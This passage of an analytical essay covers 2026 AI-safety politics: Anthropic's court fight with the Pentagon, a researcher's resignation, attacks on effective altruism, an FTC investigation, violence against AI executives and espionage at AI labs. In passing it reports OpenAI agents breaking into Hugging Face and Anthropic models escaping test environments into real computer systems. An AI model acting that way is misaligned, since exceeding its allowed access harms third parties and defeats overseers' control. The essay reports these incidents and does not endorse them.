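Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. More broadly, it warns that the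 government could punish any American firm for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other technology companies seem to share the worry. Their trade association objected in a statement on the day of the ruling (Jones, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down nearly all requests for a full-court hearing.

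### Coxon resigns

By September 2026 people were worried about real incidents as well as forecasts. In July OpenAI admitted that over a thousand of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had broken out of their testing environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests. That month, more than 1,000 employees of AI labs endorsed "pacing", which means developing models slowly enough to keep control of them. In August House Democrats demanded answers from both companies.

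On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

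Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, which gave him an answer to anyone who suspected him of advertising. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest, but he had criticised both companies.

His complaint was also milder than the headlines. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. That paranoia resembles the enmity in the 2013 racing model.

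Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, which means far fewer people will have read them. The polling firm Blue Rose Research offered better evidence that the public noticed, suggesting that the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the whole previous year.

That previous year included the July break-ins and the appeal by 1,000 employees. If Blue Rose is right, one man's resignation affected opinion more than the public misbehavior of AI systems had, so the warning was more than a by-product of AI's growing power. Other events also contributed, though. Anthropic published an assessment of its break-ins on 9 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared within days, and Altman and Musk then endorsed pacing too. Researchers had resigned over safety before, from Google and other companies, but reached far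 smaller audiences. People probably listened to Coxon because of what they had read about AI over the summer.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration replied within a week or so. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". He also rejected an international slowdown.

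Hegseth had accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called their ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the campaign to two fears: that regulation would help China, and that a slowdown would sink a stock market held up by AI shares. On this account, officials used culture-war language to discredit worries about AI before they could lead to legislation.

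EA was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, about 70% of its members leaned left, 69% were men, 75% were white, and their average age was 32. Some had argued for open borders. Few Americans had any attachment to the movement, so attacking it carried little risk, whereas attacking everyone who worried about AI would have meant attacking most of the electorate.

The polls suggest that the tactic did not calm people. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A single poll can't show a rise, but Forlini thinks hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Worry about AI was still bipartisan after several weeks of official attacks. The attacks may have helped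 publicise it, but Coxon, Amodei and the attackers were all in the news together, so nobody can separate their effects.

### Who posted the attacks

Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project was one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, tried to find out who was behind the online part of the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks and sorted their posts into nine themes. One was that EA is a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the model tester METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

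All these arguments were old, and mentions of each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay also explains the sudden interest in METR. A large share of the posts came from an overlapping set of accounts connected to the White House and the AI industry. These accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

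Johnston campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, so he is a party to this argument. His method also has limits unrelated to his views. He searched for the attacks and then looked at who was making them, which is a good way to find the loudest critics but can't show what share of all critics have ties to the industry, or how many people without such ties agreed with the critics.

A sudden spike in criticism does not show coordination, because a resignation that X displayed more than 100 million times would provoke its critics at the same time even if they had never spoken to each other. Payments, shared instructions or nearly identical wording would be better evidence. The argument about liability law is also a respectable policy position, and it seems unfair to count it as an attack.

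Johnston acknowledges that several of the heaviest posters had no known links to the industry, and that a few came from the left and dismissed the fears as corporate hype. He also accepts that safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His most solid finding, which holds even if there was no hidden plan, is that official and industry accounts joined the attack in public while other posters accused safety advocates of running a bought-and-paid-for influence campaign.

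### The critics' case

Kevin Bass made the critics' argument about money on 14 September. He wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures (Bass, 2026). Bass values the shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, which would make them most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's money supports METR, which Amodei proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which backs journalism about AI in magazines such as TIME. Bass concludes that the same donors are "selling the problem, and then selling the solution", and that alarm about AI grows whenever Anthropic's shares go up, whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

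The figures are Bass's own, but the conflict of interest does not depend on them. METR already had ties to frontier labs through its staff, and Bass adds a donor who would lose money if Anthropic failed. Readers deserve to know who funds the journalism.

Bass then goes too far. He writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but the money he traces comes from a shareholder's foundation, not from the company. He also treats Coxon as a product of the same machine, though Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives as it prepared to sell shares to the public, which was unlikely to help its investors. The theory that alarm grows regardless of the facts is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report of the largest break-in in the summer of 2026, since OpenAI does not owe its size to Moskovitz.

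The ideological complaint is that a small, wealthy and politically lopsided movement has gained great influence over a technology that affects everyone. Some people inside the field had made much the same complaint about its insularity. This is a reason to include more kinds of people in the debate, but it has no bearing on whether an AI model can escape from a test. Some critics also blame the warnings for the attack on Altman's house.

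The critics would be easier to answer if someone other than EA donors paid for testing. The government already has an institute that tests models. Officials who distrust METR's funding could have that institute do the same work with public money, without calling anyone un-American.

### A lawsuit over talk of slowing down

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders were forming an illegal agreement between competitors when they publicly supported slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety together. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

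Competitors do not break American antitrust law just by saying the same thing. Plaintiffs have to show that the competitors agreed to act together, and public endorsements of an idea are weak evidence of that. But an agreement between companies to delay a better product would closely resemble what the law forbids, even if their reason is fear of a catastrophe. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed the idea of guidance from regulators.

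Silence would have prevented this suit, so it is the best example from 2026 for people who favoured keeping quiet. But the defendants are four very large companies that can afford the lawyers. The suit may do more harm later if other executives decide it is safer not to discuss a slowdown at all.

### An accord and a task force

About two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump invited AI leaders to lunch to sign a safety accord. Amodei, Brockman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were among those who signed it at the White House on 29 September. The accord was voluntary, and after the lunch Trump said he supported self-regulation.

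The president also set up the Super Intelligence Force. One of its chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that protects American consumers and enforces competition law. In early October the force responded to what officials called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that every AI company must immediately report and fix safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

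On paper this is stricter than the reporting deadlines in the California and New York laws. But an announcement is easier to revoke than a law, as Biden's executive order was, and companies may well have signed the accord hoping to avoid legislation. Still, an administration that had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris was now telling companies to report their accidents. It seems very unlikely that this would have happened without public attention.

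The administration was therefore attacking people who warned about AI while adopting a little of what they wanted. This is less contradictory than it looks, because officials objected to laws, treaties, a slowdown and the movement that had asked for them, but not to having power of their own over AI companies.

### The FTC investigates, and names METR

On 30 September, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls this the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. The agency said it wanted to find out whether the companies had broken the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that CBS and ABC both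 had confirmation from the agency, but neither described any specific conduct under investigation.

Officials gave confusing accounts of when the FTC investigation began. An FTC spokesperson told CBS that the agency had opened it in the summer. A senior official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that this was before the Hugging Face incident, according to Constantin. OpenAI disclosed that incident in July, so "a few weeks" is probably too short. If Ferguson did start before July, neither the Hugging Face disclosure nor Coxon can have been the cause.

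The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI its first known demands on Wednesday 14 October, and CBS News confirmed them with the agency the next day (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each company received more than fifty pages requesting documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials are relevant because a company that advertises its product as safe while hiding evidence to the contrary may be deceiving its customers. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

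On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned in its filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand appears to confirm the warning. It may, but a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, without naming them. Companies selling shares also have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

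Most of this looks like ordinary oversight. The models had broken into other people's computers, which would give a regulator good reason to ask questions even if nobody at either company had mentioned extinction. People with no sympathy for Trump's campaign were also scrutinizing the companies. House Democrats had questioned the labs in August, and on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

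The investigation is open to suspicion for two reasons. Ferguson runs it while helping to lead a presidential task force on the same companies, in an administration already fighting Anthropic in court. By 26 October, the only companies the FTC had confirmed sending document demands to were Anthropic and OpenAI, although CNN and The Indian Express had reported that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests. The FTC has said more demands will follow. If Meta and Google receive them, the charge of selective treatment will be much weaker.

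*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a "prominent safety watchdog", and CBS reported that the FTC planned to request information from it. Unlike the labs, METR sells nothing to consumers, and the FTC Act mostly covers organisations that operate for profit. But METR tests the labs' models, so it may have records that would help investigators, and an agency can ask a witness for documents without accusing it of anything.

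METR's name reached reporters before any demand had gone out, and two weeks after it became a favourite target of the online campaign, so readers could easily take it for a suspect. By mid-October the agency had said only that it would contact outside AI organisations later, and by the end of the month it had not confirmed sending METR a demand. If METR does receive fifty pages of questions like those sent to the labs, it will have to answer them on a nonprofit's budget. Encode's experience with OpenAI's much shorter list suggests how disruptive that can be.

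METR had tested models and published the results, which is about as low-profile as AI safety work gets once companies depend on it. That low profile did not protect it from critics, who took an interest when Amodei suggested giving it a larger role.

To stay silent, the labs would have had to hide the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, and the FTC then demanded documents about them. A company that had said nothing might have escaped the questions, at least until a victim noticed. If regulators want to keep hearing about such incidents, they will need to treat concealment more harshly than disclosure. The labs can also expect more questions from Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) already lists AI companies among the subjects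 that lawmakers say they will investigate.

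## Violence against people who build AI

Extremists attacked technologists long before AI risk was widely known. Those earlier attacks are a useful comparison for the violence of 2025 and 2026 because the attackers cannot have been reacting to publicity about AI safety.

### Whom extremists attacked before 2014

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with sixteen bombs over seventeen years, starting in 1978. He targeted computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives because he thought they represented an industrial system that was destroying human freedom. In 1993, one of his bombs badly injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. But Kaczynski blamed a wide range of people for technology, and the three he killed were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist.

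Kaczynski also feared that people would lose control to machines, by handing over more and more decisions until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He made this argument in the manifesto that the Washington Post published in 1995, before the Singularity Institute existed. Bill Joy, a friend of Gelernter's, quoted the passage in his 2000 Wired essay and admitted that he saw some merit in it. Joy was borrowing from a terrorist to write a public warning, the reverse of what people who blame such warnings for violence would expect.

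In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly "Individuals Tending Towards the Wild") bombed two professors. The group attacked Mexican universities thirteen times between 2011 and 2013 and claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher. It mainly hated nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, but it also predicted that self-aware AI would dominate the world. In 2012 two Italian anarchists shot and wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company.

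The attackers noticed most of these victims because of their technical work or business, and staying quiet about the dangers of AI would not have protected them. The attackers left the AI safety field alone, even though its main institute had at first wanted to build the kind of machine Kaczynski feared most. This is only slight evidence that obscurity protected the field, because a field that small could easily have escaped attack by luck.

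### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group from the fringe of the rationalist community, which is known for worrying about AI. Reporters have connected the group with six deaths, but its link to that community does not establish that AI was the motive.

The group's alleged leader, Jack LaSota, wrote a blog under the name Ziz and fell out with rationalist organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) lists AI as one of the group's preoccupations. Two of the six people who died were members.

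| Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, 2022 | Two other members, Dao and Leatham | Awaiting trial early in 2026 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, 31 December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle, a member | Prosecutors filed charges in June 2026; she had earlier denied killing them |
| Curtis Lind, 17 January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial early in 2026; could face the death penalty |
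| David Maland, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Awaiting trial in September 2026; could face the death penalty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt, a member, 20 January 2025 | Nobody | Died in the same shoot-out as Maland |

Lind was the landlord of Borhanian, Dao and Leatham in Vallejo, California. According to Courthouse News, the tenants attacked him two days before the sheriff was due to evict them, and he shot Borhanian dead. Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with her murder, holding them responsible for the fight. Someone killed Lind before he could testify against them. Prosecutors allege that Snyder did it to stop him from testifying, as Open Vallejo reported in *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025).

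Maland, a Border Patrol agent, had pulled over a car that Youngblut was driving in Vermont. Youngblut's lawyers told the court that there were reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the official account (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year, and the judge complained about how long the two sides were taking to share evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

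The prosecutor alleges that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths with people he has not identified (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). He does not claim to know who fired the shots. LaSota faces a federal gun charge in Maryland and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*). Courthouse News noted in 2025 that no prosecutor had charged LaSota with any of the killings.

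The Zizians' alleged victims were a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents, none of whom built AI. The motives prosecutors have publicly alleged concern an eviction and a witness. Their alleged crimes therefore don't belong in a count of attacks on AI developers, although the group has damaged the reputation of the community it came from.

Secrecy would not have helped either. The group formed when most of the public had never heard of AI safety, and its members had learned about the community from the inside. Such a group may even form more easily in a small, intense circle than in a large, ordinary movement, though one case is not enough to establish that.

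### A threat at OpenAI

Members of Stop AI, a protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The group has had a policy of nonviolence from the start, which also rules out property damage. Its members liked to cite research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In November 2025 one of the group's founders, Sam Kirchner, allegedly threatened violence against OpenAI and then disappeared. OpenAI locked its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

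The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, phoned AI companies to warn their security staff about Kirchner. A nonviolence policy could not guarantee that every member would obey it, but it helped other activists recognise that something had changed. People who knew Kirchner took the danger seriously and could warn others about him, which nobody can do when a person is isolated.

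The alleged threat is much more closely connected to the field's own message than the Zizian killings are. Stop AI exists because its founders believe that AI companies may kill everyone. If they had never heard that argument, they presumably would not have been outside OpenAI's offices.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Altman was not hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told the guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a document with the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

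Investigators also found writings that they attribute to Moreno-Gama. In one, posted online before the attack, he argued that the race to build advanced AI was likely to end in human extinction. In a manifesto, he allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he was going to encourage others to kill. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), an article on anti-technology extremism, reports that Moreno-Gama had talked on a podcast months earlier about doing to chief executives what Luigi Mangione had allegedly done. New York prosecutors charged Mangione with murdering Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

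Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. After a hearing on 8 July, his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now getting treatment, and she accused the prosecution of a "false narrative". According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that his diagnosis would allow him to ask for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not asking for it yet. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

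The police also wondered whether he had help. In June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same house. They have no known link to Moreno-Gama.

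The published evidence suggests that a fear of extinction, the example of the Thompson killing, and mental illness all influenced him. Illness might explain why he acted when many other frightened people did not. The Thompson killing gave him a model that was unrelated to AI and had many admirers. In an Emerson College poll that month, 41% of voters under 30 called that killing at least somewhat acceptable. The fear of extinction explains why he would have chosen Altman. If the writings are his, this is the clearest case on record in which warnings of extinction, and not just the power and value of AI, led to violence.

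It is less clear whose silence would have prevented the violence. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement, so a young man could have got the idea that AI might cause human extinction from him, without reading anything by a safety researcher. By 2026 the idea was in bestsellers, newspapers and presidential social media posts. The safety field would have had to keep it from spreading many years earlier, before the heads of the labs took it up, and Kaczynski had already published a version of it by 1995.

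### Shots over a data centre

Four days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired thirteen shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had not built AI models or warned about them, but less than a week earlier he had supported plans for a data centre in his district. Residents were protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. There is no sign that fear of human extinction from AI motivated the shooting.

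Other attacks on technology in the same period had even less to do with AI safety. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, according to Lubrano, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges, France, and cut power to arms factories. Italian police had just detained a man in Rome for allegedly planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Earlier in the year the German group Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged a Tesla factory in 2024, left thousands of people in Berlin without electricity.

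These cases fit the common-cause explanation well. As AI grows, it needs buildings, power lines and supportive councillors, and people nearby may hate them for their own reasons. If the safety field had stayed silent since 2000, companies would still have wanted to build the Indianapolis data centre, and its neighbours would still have objected.

Lubrano regards the attack on Altman as another step in a quiet escalation over about fifteen years. He may be right, but he acknowledges that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists. Researchers have often miscategorized such attacks, and frequently class even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. The nearest substitute is an American dataset of 194 attacks on infrastructure between 1970 and mid-2025, which includes attackers with various aims. Without a proper count, nobody can tell whether attacks have become more common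 or journalists have become more likely to report them as attacks on technology.

### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Critics blamed the AI safety movement for the firebombing almost at once. They argued that if a few companies are about to kill everyone and no government will stop them, attacking those companies can look like self-defence. In their view, people who keep repeating the premises shouldn't be surprised when somebody draws the conclusion. For years, online hecklers had used the same logic to accuse safety advocates of insincerity, saying that anyone who truly believed the warnings would already be bombing AI companies.

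PauseAI, Nate Soares and Krueger all condemned violence and rejected the blame. Krueger mainly answers the hecklers by arguing that violence would not work. He expects it to discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. He also thinks it would turn AI into a security matter, making public oversight and international agreements harder to get. His strategic argument is persuasive, since the labs have thousands of employees and would carry on without any one of them. But it is less likely to deter someone experiencing psychosis, who is unlikely to be weighing the political consequences.

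Krueger also complains of a double standard. Environmentalists have been warning of catastrophe for much longer and in far greater numbers, and the people known as ecoterrorists mostly damaged property. When somebody murders a politician, most commentators blame the killer, not everyone who shares the killer's opinions. Krueger suspects that movements usually turn violent because the authorities use violence against them, and rarely because of what they believe.

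He names an awkward exception himself, the bombing of abortion clinics. This seems to be the closest parallel, because the attackers thought they were preventing mass murder and that the law had failed. Nearly all opponents of abortion have never hurt anybody, so a belief of this kind can lead a few people to violence while millions of others who hold it remain peaceful.

A reader pointed out a weak spot in Krueger's defence. Krueger had written that AI's unacceptable risks were "simply a fact" and not a violent ideology. The reader answered that members of dangerous movements also think their core beliefs are facts, and that how much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The reader did not consider campaigners for a pause dangerous, but thought they needed better arguments than this one.

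Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who once worked at MIRI, makes a narrower claim than the critics. He argues that more activism by lay people would now do more harm than good. Accepting this doesn't require thinking that the warnings were wrong or that campaigners are guilty of anything. The public has already heard the message, and each additional campaign may add more risk than understanding.

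In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about extinction, which amounts to more than 100 million adults. Prosecutors have accused one person of attacking an AI executive out of that fear, a rate of roughly one in 100 million. If activists only add to the number of worried people, each additional one adds very little danger.

But activists also try to make people care more, and their groups are tiny compared with the worried public. Kirchner helped found one such group, and Moreno-Gama had posted in PauseAI's public chat. The rate among people who seek out these groups must be far higher than one in a hundred million, which helps Critch's case. This doesn't show that the groups made either man dangerous. Someone already desperate about extinction will naturally look for others who talk about it, and if PauseAI closed its chat, they would probably find them somewhere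 less supportive of nonviolence.

Critch's conclusion also depends on the benefits, which are harder to estimate. A small increase in the risk of violence would be worth accepting if lay campaigners can help bring about a law that prevents a catastrophe, but not otherwise. The two attacks of April 2026 provide very little evidence about whether campaigners can do this.

### Closed channels and lawful critics

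According to research on political violence, people are more likely to turn to violence when they believe they have been wronged and that voting, protest and the courts can't put it right. They also usually need someone to blame. When software replaces a worker or refuses a benefit claim, no particular person seems to have made the decision, so the anger may settle on whoever is visible, such as a famous chief executive or a councillor who voted for a data centre.

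Fear of extinction differs from these grievances because the harm has not happened yet. For it to lead to violence, someone has to find the warning credible and believe that nobody will stop the danger by lawful means. Safety advocates can't give up the warning without giving up their cause, but they can influence the belief about lawful means. Telling an audience that politics is hopeless carries a risk that asking them to phone a senator does not. This is relevant to the argument that the field's insularity left public anger unorganised.

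Opponents of data centres can win by lawful means, as the local ballot measures of November 2026 showed. People who fear superintelligence have no comparable vote to win, and they have watched SB 1047 fail and Bores lose. This doesn't excuse a firebomb, but it makes it easier for an angry person to conclude that the political system is closed to them.

Lubrano wants better protection for people and infrastructure, but he warns against treating lawful critics as extremists. Most people who worry that AI will take jobs, harm the environment or cause human extinction do not advocate violence. He argues that if officials treat these concerns as a security threat, they will confirm what the most radical people already say and may radicalize others. The administration officials who called effective altruism dangerous in the autumn of 2026 came close to this mistake.

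As chief executives hire more guards, attackers may look for people who are easier to reach. Animal rights extremists sent bombs to university scientists and harassed them for years, and some of the scientists gave up their research. AI researchers on open campuses and local officials whose addresses are public have far less security than Altman does, and most could not afford to buy it.

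## Spying on AI companies and researchers

Spies usually want to benefit from AI development, whereas someone who firebombs an executive's house wants to stop it. What spies try to steal is therefore a clue to their motives. In the known cases, they mostly went after chips, computing systems and business information, which would be worth stealing even if nobody had ever warned about superintelligence.

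### A break-in at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In April 2023 executives told the staff and the board about the break-in, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024.

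Nobody has established the hacker's motive, so the case is little evidence of whether warnings or products attracted the attack. The attack worried Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI later and wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He has said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denies.

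### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Much more is known about Linwei Ding, because a jury heard the evidence. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he joined Google as an engineer in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in the files. Ding also founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system.

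The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

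Ding began copying files six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost a year before the pause letter. He took plans for machines that train AI and used them to pitch a start-up. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how he cited China's national AI policies to investors and told a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government that he would help the country build internationally competitive computing power. He was appealing to industrial policy, and could have done so even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

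### Phishing in 2024

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that someone had sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people in American universities, companies and government. All the recipients seemed to have ties to one leading AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Proofpoint thought the sender probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, and noted recent news of American plans to limit China's access to the technology.

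That October, OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had also sent malicious emails to its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. OpenAI said it had blocked the emails. Proofpoint had tracked the same group, and if it was right about the timing, the prospect of losing access to a useful product prompted the attacks.

### The bug in the conference room

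In September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a hidden recording device in its San Francisco offices. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, according to *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the device was in a conference room where executives had discussed research, product plans and business opportunities (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the files of numbers that hold a trained model.

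Prosecutors gave reasons to suspect a foreign government. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) summarises their memo arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail. A member of the Saudi royal family had allegedly pressed him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and he had booked a one-way flight there that was due to leave three days after his arrest. A Saudi military official then allegedly paid for his family's journey.

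But Alfozan is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026).

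Even on the prosecutors' account, the royal wanted an experienced engineer for a national AI project, and Alfozan answered that he would stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. A foreign government has ordinary economic reasons to want such an engineer. Governments also sought insiders at technology companies before AI was so valuable. The US Department of Justice has accused Saudi officials of persuading two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to hand over private data about dissidents. No public evidence connects that case with Alfozan's.

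### Nvidia, Palantir and Claude

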